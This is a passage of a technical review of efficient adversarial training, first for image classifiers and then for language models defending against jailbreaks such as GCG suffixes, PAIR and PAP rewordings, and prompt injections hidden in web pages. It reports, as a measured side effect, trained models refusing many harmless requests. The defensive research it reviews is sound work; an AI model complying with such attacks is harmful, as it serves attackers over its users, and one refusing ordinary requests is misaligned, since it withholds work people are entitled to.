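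### Does it pay to choose carefully?

Ye and colleagues came to a different conclusion about random selection. One of their rules selects each image with probability proportional to 1/|margin|, where the margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. An image with a margin of 0.1 is therefore 20 times as likely to be attacked as one with a margin of 2. The rule is also likely to select narrowly misclassified images, which BulletTrain does not attack.

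Their other rule favours images whose weight gradients point in nearly the same direction as the batch's average gradient. Training starts with two epochs of random selection, after which both rules make a new selection for every batch. They compared the rules with training that attacks every image using PGD-10. All the partial methods attacked 25% of each batch, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

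| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD-40 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attacks | 98.98 | 0.00 | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| All images attacked | 97.78 | 91.14 | 78.73 | 38.02 |
| 25%, random | 97.37 | 88.98 | 71.28 | 30.23 |
| 25%, by margin | 98.11 | 91.25 | 79.32 | 40.25 |
| 25%, by gradient | 98.26 | 90.77 | 73.48 | 32.19 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing by margin beat random selection by ten points and also beat attacking every image. But the baselines are unusually weak. PGD training of an 18-layer network normally reaches around 50% under PGD at this budget. A network trained without attacks normally scores about 0%, but here it scored 11.55%. Random selection also lowered clean accuracy by seven points compared with full adversarial training, whereas Losch and colleagues found that attacking fewer images raised it. The networks were probably undertrained.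 The paper lists AutoAttack among its tests, but its results tables contain only PGD-40 scores, with no repeated runs.

The study by Losch and colleagues is stronger evidence because it used AutoAttack, several datasets and repeated random selections. But its subsets were fixed, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from reselecting images for every batch. A fair test would compare margin-based and random selection, both redone for every batch, in a well-tuned training run.

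### Training on a weighted subset

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, dropped images instead of leaving them unattacked. They extended the work a year later in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022). A coreset is a small weighted subset that can stand in for a full dataset. Theirs is meant to give nearly the same weight gradient as all the images together:

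min over S, γ of ‖ Σ (i in V) ∇θ ℓᵢ − Σ (j in S) γⱼ ∇θ ℓⱼ ‖

V is the full training set, S is the coreset and γⱼ is the weight of image j. Each ℓ is the loss on the attacked version of an image, so the program has to attack the whole training set before it can choose the coreset. If three images have the gradient (1, 0) and a fourth has (0, 1), their sum is (3, 1). Keeping one of the three with a weight of 3 and the fourth with a weight of 1 gives the same sum from half the images.

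Finding the best subset of a large dataset is intractable, so Dolatabadi and colleagues used two existing approximate methods, CRAIG and GradMatch, which build the subset one item at a time. They also saved computation by comparing only the last layer's gradients and by selecting whole batches instead of individual images.

Their convergence guarantee explains why the subset should match the full gradient. Let L be the adversarial loss over all the data, θ* the best weights, and Γₜ the mismatch between the two gradients at step t. For a loss that is convex in the weights, the best result in T steps satisfies

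min over t of L(θₜ) − L(θ*) ≤ Δσ/√T + (Δ/T) · Σ Γₜ

Here Δ bounds the distance between the weights and θ*, and σ bounds how fast the loss can change. The first term shrinks as training gets longer. The second is proportional to the average mismatch, so a poor subset leaves an error that more training can't remove. In a second version of the theorem, for strongly convex losses, later mismatches count for more than earlier ones, so there is reason to keep the subset up to date.

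The theorem assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. It also assumes full gradient descent and an exact solution of the attacker's problem. The theorem is a reason to try gradient matching, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work for a real network.

### How well coresets work

In most of their main experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues chose a new coreset every 15 or 20 epochs. To test how often selection is needed, they trained a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with coresets of half the data. With GradMatch, choosing a new coreset every epoch gave 49.77% robust accuracy in 582 minutes, and choosing one every ten epochs gave 48.98% in 523 minutes. Frequent selection added relatively little time because the selection attack took one step, while the training attack took ten.

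Each run starts with some epochs on the full dataset. The algorithm compensates by skipping later epochs, so a 50% coreset still halves the training time. With an 18-layer network and PGD training on CIFAR-10, GradMatch cut the time from 293 minutes to 148. Robust accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts rose from 41.39% to 45.23%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.14% to 80.67%.

It seems odd that less data should give more robustness. The likely reason is robust overfitting, the gradual loss of test robustness in long runs. The results for the wide network support this:

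| Data and schedule | Clean (%) | PGD-50, 10 restarts (%) | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images, 120 epochs | 86.25 | 45.49 | 2,713 |
| GradMatch, 50%, 120 epochs | 83.47 | 42.16 | 1,364 |
| All images, 60 epochs | 86.79 | 48.86 | 1,024 |
| GradMatch, 50%, 60 epochs | 84.28 | 48.98 | 523 |

Simply halving the number of epochs was faster than using a coreset for 120 epochs, and gave 6.7 points more robustness and higher clean accuracy. The coreset also helped with the shorter schedule, halving the time again but lowering clean accuracy by 2.5 points. But no run used all the images for 30 epochs, which would take about the same time and might have done as well.

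Dolatabadi and colleagues also compared the two strategies directly on the 18-layer network. Keeping the other half of the images as clean examples, instead of dropping them, raised clean accuracy from 80.67% to 84.31% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.23% to 40.05%. It added only five minutes to the training time.

They reported AutoAttack results only for perceptual adversarial training, which limits a learned measure of visual difference instead of the change to each pixel. In those results, training on coresets reduced accuracy by more than the averages suggest. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, mean accuracy over five attacks hardly changed, at 53.23% with all images and 53.17% with GradMatch. But accuracy under AutoAttack with a per-pixel budget of 4/255 fell from 68.89% to 60.64%. A large gain against an attack that bends the image hid this loss in the average. On CIFAR-10, accuracy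 under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell by about four points.

### Fewer images and one attack step

Kaufmann and colleagues dropped images from FGSM-RS training once, at the third epoch, choosing them either at random or by loss. The loss-based version removed equal numbers of images with the highest and lowest losses. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over 30 runs.

| Images dropped | Chosen by | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Minutes |
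| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 79.68 | 44.59 | 30.2 |
| 20% | Random | 73.26 | 39.63 | 25.6 |
| 20% | Loss | 70.71 | 37.84 | 26.4 |
| 60% | Random | 64.04 | 33.54 | 16.0 |
| 60% | Loss | 50.64 | 25.32 | 16.6 |

Dropping 60% of the images at random nearly halved the training time but lowered robust accuracy by 11 points. Wong and colleagues had cut FGSM-RS training from 30 epochs to 15 and lost only about one point under PGD. For a short single-step run, training for fewer epochs is better than dropping images.

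On MNIST, dropping 60% of the examples based on their loss gave a score of 70.11%, compared with 70.05% for the full dataset. This 0.06-point difference is meaningless because individual runs varied by more than seven points, though Kaufmann and colleagues present it as a gain. The result does suggest that many MNIST images are redundant.

On CIFAR-10, removing the images with the lowest loss reduced both clean and robust accuracy the most. Removing those with the highest loss was only slightly worse for robustness than removing images at random. This is compatible with the finding that attacks on easy images contribute least, because an image can help the model learn what a class looks like even if attacking it adds little. Easy images are therefore better candidates for skipping the attack than for removal.

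Catastrophic overfitting seems to have been uncommon in all the CIFAR-10 settings, since the standard deviation of the AutoAttack scores never exceeded 1.5 points. Coresets also worked with single-step training. When Dolatabadi and colleagues added GradMatch to a 60-epoch FGSM-RS run, training time fell from 31 minutes to 16 and robust accuracy barely changed (47.88% against 47.54%), although clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points. A collapsed network would have scored close to zero on their PGD-50 test. In both studies, the program attacked every image it kept.

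It is still unclear whether single-step training becomes less stable when most images in a batch are unattacked. Losch and colleagues report that their findings extend to single-step attacks. But they tested networks after each drop in the learning rate and kept the one with the best AutoAttack score, which could hide a collapse at other times. At the per-pixel budget of 8/255, they also had to use smaller attack steps (ten steps of 1/255) to avoid what they call catastrophic forgetting when the attacked subset was small. If short attacks have the same problem, a small ρ could make a collapse more likely.

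A direct test would be to train FGSM-RS with several values of ρ and many random seeds, measuring accuracy under a strong attack every few dozen batches. Attacking 30% of the images in single-step training saves at most 35% of the computation, so the possible benefit is modest.

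## 2024–2026: cheaper adversarial training for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often get around this by rewording a request or adding text to it. Adversarial training can help by teaching the model to refuse even under attack. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply, instead of robust accuracy. Attacks on text take far more computation than attacks on images, and the main way to save computation has been to attack the model's internal numbers instead of the text.

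### Why text attacks take so much computation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers. PGD works on images because it can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but an attack on text can only swap one token for another. The gradient can help choose which swaps to try, but it describes the effect of tiny changes, so it predicts the effect of a swap poorly. The attack therefore has to try many swaps and run the model on each. It can't try every combination, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

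GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a widely used attack of this kind, searches for a suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of a request. Each GCG step takes 513 forward runs and one backward run, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024). A PGD step takes one of each. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on an A100 GPU.

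### R2D2: keeping a pool of attacks

Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless trained a model on GCG attacks, using a method called R2D2. It keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks and does the following for each of 500 updates:

1. Pick eight attacks from the pool at random.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the weights using the improved attacks and some ordinary conversations.

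Every 50 updates, the program restarts 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The training loss has three parts:

−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + ordinary training loss

Here x is the attacked request, t is the harmful answer the attack is meant to produce, and r is a fixed refusal. The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third preserves the model's usefulness.

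Mazeika and colleagues took the idea of reusing attacks from free adversarial training, although continuing a stored attack on the same example is closer to ATTA, also from 2019. Their training run improved stored attacks 4,000 times, and the whole run took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Generating 4,000 fresh attacks at 20 minutes each would have taken about 1,333 GPU-hours.

GCG succeeded against the trained model in 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had standard safety training. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training might need to include several different attacks.

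Some of the robustness also came from refusing too much. The R2D2 model had partly learned to recognize a style of writing. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless requests phrased as commands, like the harmful requests in its training data, but often answered requests phrased as polite questions, even harmful ones.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over tokens by attacking the embeddings, which can change by small amounts. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request and limits its Euclidean length to ε. The attack is a version of PGD with ten steps:

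δ ← project(δ + α · sign(∇_δ log p(t | e + δ)))

Here e stands for the embeddings of the request, and the projection shortens any δᵢ that is longer than ε. The attack makes one particular harmful answer, t, more likely, whereas the usual attack on an image classifier tries to cause any error. The training loss is

−0.5 · log p(r | e + δ) + 0.5 · log p(t | e + δ) − log p(a | q)

where q is an ordinary request and a is its answer. The three terms have the same purposes as in R2D2. CAT almost stops rewarding progress on the first two terms once they pass a threshold, because models that went further tended to refuse harmless requests.

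A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how much the odds of refusing, rather than giving the harmful answer, have risen compared with the original model. The loss is lowest when the odds under attack have risen by a set factor, which is e² (about 7.4) with the settings for the small Gemma model. A larger increase raises the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

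One R2D2 attack update takes 2,570 forward and backward passes, counted separately, while one CAT attack takes 20, a 128-fold difference. For whole training runs, Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. They report a reduction of at least 299-fold, which is the figure for CAPO; the same counts give 708-fold for CAT.

These ratios are probably too high because they are based on 2,000 updates for R2D2, while *HarmBench* reports 500. With 500 updates, the saving falls to 75-fold for CAPO and 177-fold for CAT. The estimated saving in running time is similar for CAT. At the measured 3.2 seconds per update, its 780 updates would take about 42 minutes on one A100, roughly 1/185 of R2D2's 128 GPU-hours.

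Shortening the attack saves less when the attack is a smaller share of the total computation. CAT attacks only about one example in eight, so its ten attack steps account for 53% of the computation, and using one step instead of ten would reduce the total by 48%. In CAPO, which attacks every example, the same change would reduce the total by 75%.

### Does it stop attacks written in text?

No real user can send a perturbed embedding, so CAT is useful only if the robustness carries over to text. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this with 40 harmful requests, so each request changes an attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The first two columns of figures show attack success rates in percent, and the last shows the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

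| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70.0 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5.0 | 15.0 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25.0 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5.0 | 40.0 | 65.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 100 |

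Robustness carried over well to GCG but much less reliably to rewritten requests, and CAT barely helped Mistral against PAIR. The attacks used in training were essential, because CAPO training without them lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by only 2.5 points.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, a text attack. But the p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, all from versions of Gemma, so the correlation doesn't show that a model's loss under embedding attacks predicts its robustness to text attacks in general.

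### Perturbing deeper layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues developed in 2024, perturbs the signals in a later layer instead of the embeddings. In the form given by He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, the loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over H̃ near H of ℓ(f(x; H̃), y)

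H contains the signals at the chosen layer, and H̃ is the perturbed version that replaces them. The first term is the ordinary loss, and λ sets the weight of the attack. The layers before the chosen one don't depend on the perturbation, so a program could in principle compute their output once and reuse it for every attack step.

He and colleagues compared the methods on language models that they had turned into classifiers, for example to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on this task, the results were:

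| Training | Computation per update (10¹² operations) | GCG success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 97 |
| R2D2 | 3,750.4 | 58 |
| CAT | 184.5 | 8 |
| LAT | 167.0 | 2 |
| Low-rank method | 139.8 | 15 |

The paper's own low-rank method saves computation in two ways. First, it freezes the model and trains only a correction to the signals in one layer. The correction can change those signals in only a few directions, so it has about 0.007% as many weights as the whole model. Second, the method runs the attack on a smaller copy of the model, which leaves out the quarter of the feed-forward neurons that seem to matter least for the loss.

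Across three models, the method reduced computation per update by an average of 29.6% compared with LAT, and peak memory by 57–74%. Robustness fell in every case; on the smallest model, GCG's success rate rose from 14% to 33%. Removing half of the neurons instead of a quarter raised it to 89%, presumably because perturbations found on such a reduced copy no longer worked on the full model.

He and colleagues estimate that an attack of eight PGD steps takes about two-thirds of LAT's computation. Reducing the attack to two steps would halve the total, saving more than the low-rank method does, though the model might become less robust.

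### What embedding attacks miss

CAT searches only a small region around the original request. For Mistral 7B, it can move each token's embedding by at most 5% of the average embedding length. If two embeddings have average length and are roughly perpendicular, they are about 28 times that far apart, so the region would contain no text other than the request itself. Perturbations also can't add words, so the search can't include longer paraphrases.

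*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) starts some of its embedding attacks from paraphrases. It first uses PAP, an attack that takes little compute, to write persuasive rewordings of each harmful request, then perturbs the embeddings of either a rewording or the original. The attack can then reach points near many different texts without searching over tokens at every update.

They compared this with several alternatives on Zephyr 7B. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeded. The last column is the share of safe but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

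| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Safe requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| LAT | 62.5 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Paraphrases and CAT, separately | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
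| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

A model trained only on paraphrases was still vulnerable to GCG, and one trained only with CAT was still vulnerable to paraphrases. Training on both kinds of attack separately reduced the overall attack success rate from 67.5% to 22.5%, so most of the benefit came from using both. Perturbing the paraphrases, as MixAT does, reduced it further to 15%, a difference of three requests if the test used 40. MixAT's clearer advantage over separate training is that the model refused fewer safe requests.

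Adding GCG attacks to MixAT's training lowered the overall attack success rate to 7.5% but took eight times as much computation. MixAT made Llama 3 8B more robust, but the trained model answered only 40% of safe requests, compared with 98% for the original model.

PAIR results vary widely between studies. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a 60% success rate against the released R2D2 model, and *MixAT* reports 7.5%. The difference could come from the choice of the second language model, which PAIR uses to rewrite the requests.

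Training on the same embedding attacks can also work better if it concentrates on the hardest examples. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaced the average loss with a formula that gives high-loss examples more weight. For example, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 might get 12% and 88% of the weight instead of half each. Average attack success against CAPO-trained Mistral fell from 44.1% to 20.6% with similar compute. When they applied one version to CAT on Llama 3 8B, the model resisted every attack but answered only 65% of harmless requests.

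### Training on short suffixes

Adversarial training can also save computation if it still attacks text but uses shorter suffixes. A longer suffix makes an attack stronger because the attacker can choose more tokens, but it also makes the search slower and uses more memory. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, found that training on short suffixes can help a model resist attacks with longer ones.

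They proved a bound for a simplified transformer that sees examples of a linear rule in its input and has to apply the rule to a new case. The attacker can alter the last M examples by a limited amount, which stands in for adding a suffix of M tokens. The bound on the trained model's error depends on

√M_test / M_train

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and testing. If an attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the suffixes in training need to be only twice as long to keep this ratio the same. The theory doesn't give the exact length required, because the bound leaves out constant factors.

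Fu and colleagues then trained five real language models on GCG attacks with suffixes of different lengths. Attack success rates rose and fell with the same ratio. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

"Short" here refers to the number of tokens in the suffix, not the number of attack steps. A search for a 20-token suffix can take as many steps as a search for a 120-token one. The closest equivalent in image training is a smaller perturbation budget, so the result doesn't show that attacks with few steps are enough.

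### A theory of why embedding attacks work

If the region around a request contains no other text, it is puzzling that CAT protects against text attacks at all. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, addressed this by adding an embedding layer to the simplified transformer. They trained it with perturbed embeddings and tested it with perturbed inputs. The error under attack is at most of the order of

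(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + constant

N is the number of examples in the input, and M is the number that the attacker alters, each by at most ρ. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, and σ_min is the smallest. The bound falls as ε increases, so larger embedding perturbations in training should protect better against changes to the input.

The theory explains the results only partly. Inputs in the simplified model can change by small amounts, whereas tokens can't, so the bound doesn't cover replacing one token with another. The formula for the trained model also suggests a drawback to a large ε. With the embedding matrix fixed, the model's predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero is perfectly robust but useless, like a language model that refuses every request.

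Fu and Wang used the bound to design ER-CAT, a method that penalizes differences between the singular values. It increased training time by 9% to 36%. They measured usefulness by how often a model's answers beat those of an older model. CAT lowered this score for Mistral 7B from 91.0% to 15.8%, while ER-CAT lowered it to 29.1%. ER-CAT also scored much higher than CAT on Vicuna 7B (65.1% against 36.7%), but lower on Llama 3.1 8B (29.7% against 45.7%).

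The new penalty may not be responsible for the gains. Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT, which could preserve usefulness by itself. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect on usefulness or robustness.

### More attack steps, less useful models

A test on prompt injection, a different kind of attack, shows that a longer inner loop can do harm. In a prompt injection, the user's request is harmless, but an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tried to defend Llama-3.1-8B by inserting ten adjustable embeddings into the injected text. For each training example, they adjusted the embeddings for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injected instruction, then updated the model with DPO, a loss that trains a model to prefer one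 response to another.

They tried three positions for the embeddings. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Attack steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 98.1 | 46.5 |
| Fixed text injections | – | 1.8 | 46.7 |
| Embeddings at random positions | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 |
| Embeddings at random positions | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 |
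| Embeddings between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 |
| Embeddings between sentences | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| Embeddings at the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 |
| Embeddings at the end | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 |

Doubling the number of steps lowered attack success at every position but also reduced general ability. This loss was worst between sentences, where the MMLU-Pro score fell from 45.2% to 25.9% while attack success fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. None of the six versions beat training on fixed text injections.

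Besides the number of steps, the size of the perturbation may be a cause. Chen and colleagues describe no limit on it, and their optimizer changes each value in the perturbation by a similar amount at every step, so ten steps could move the embeddings about twice as far as five. In PGD training, the same limit would apply regardless of the number of steps.

The attack success rates also come from an easy test, which uses six fixed ways of inserting an instruction. These attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against the model trained on fixed injections, but an attack that searched through up to 800 injections succeeded 89.1% of the time. The small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence of how well the models resist strong attacks.

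Chen and colleagues returned to searching over text. Their program had other language models write and score 240 candidate injections for each training example, which took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. Training on the resulting examples with DPO reduced the success rate of the 800-injection attack from 89.1% to 29.2%. Replacing DPO with their own loss, SecPO, reduced it to 12.3%.

They then reused the injections found for Llama to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in seven hours on eight H200s. With SecPO, the same attack succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed injections. With DPO, the reused injections lowered the rate only to 60.9%, so training on outdated attacks may depend more on a good loss function. Ensemble adversarial training also had the advantage of precomputed attacks in 2017.

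### Do language models suffer the same collapse?

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, general ability fell with more attack steps, while resistance to the test attack improved. This isn't catastrophic overfitting, which occurs with fewer steps and reduces that resistance.

Xhonneux and colleagues ran a closer equivalent of FGSM training, using CAPO to train Gemma 2B with a single attack step of length ε. The model did not collapse under GCG, whose success rate fell from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training. The model lost 2.5 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 1.4 after ten-step training.

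But this doesn't rule out a collapse. The single-step model was tested only with GCG, which relies partly on gradients and could fail because of gradient masking. A ten-step embedding attack with the same ε would be a more direct test. CAPO training also lasted only 360 updates, whereas FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 usually runs for thousands of updates before it collapses. Only one value of ε was tested, and even plain FGSM training is stable on images when ε is small.

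R2D2 and CAT models often resist attacks like those used in training but fail against others. A collapsed image network has a similar weakness, but it fails against stronger attacks within the perturbation limit used in training, while paraphrases lie outside the region that CAT searches. The published scores are also for finished models, so they can't show whether robustness dropped suddenly during training.

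Checking for a collapse would take little computation by the standards of language models. Researchers could train with one attack step at several values of ε and, every few dozen updates, test the model with a many-step embedding attack at the same ε.
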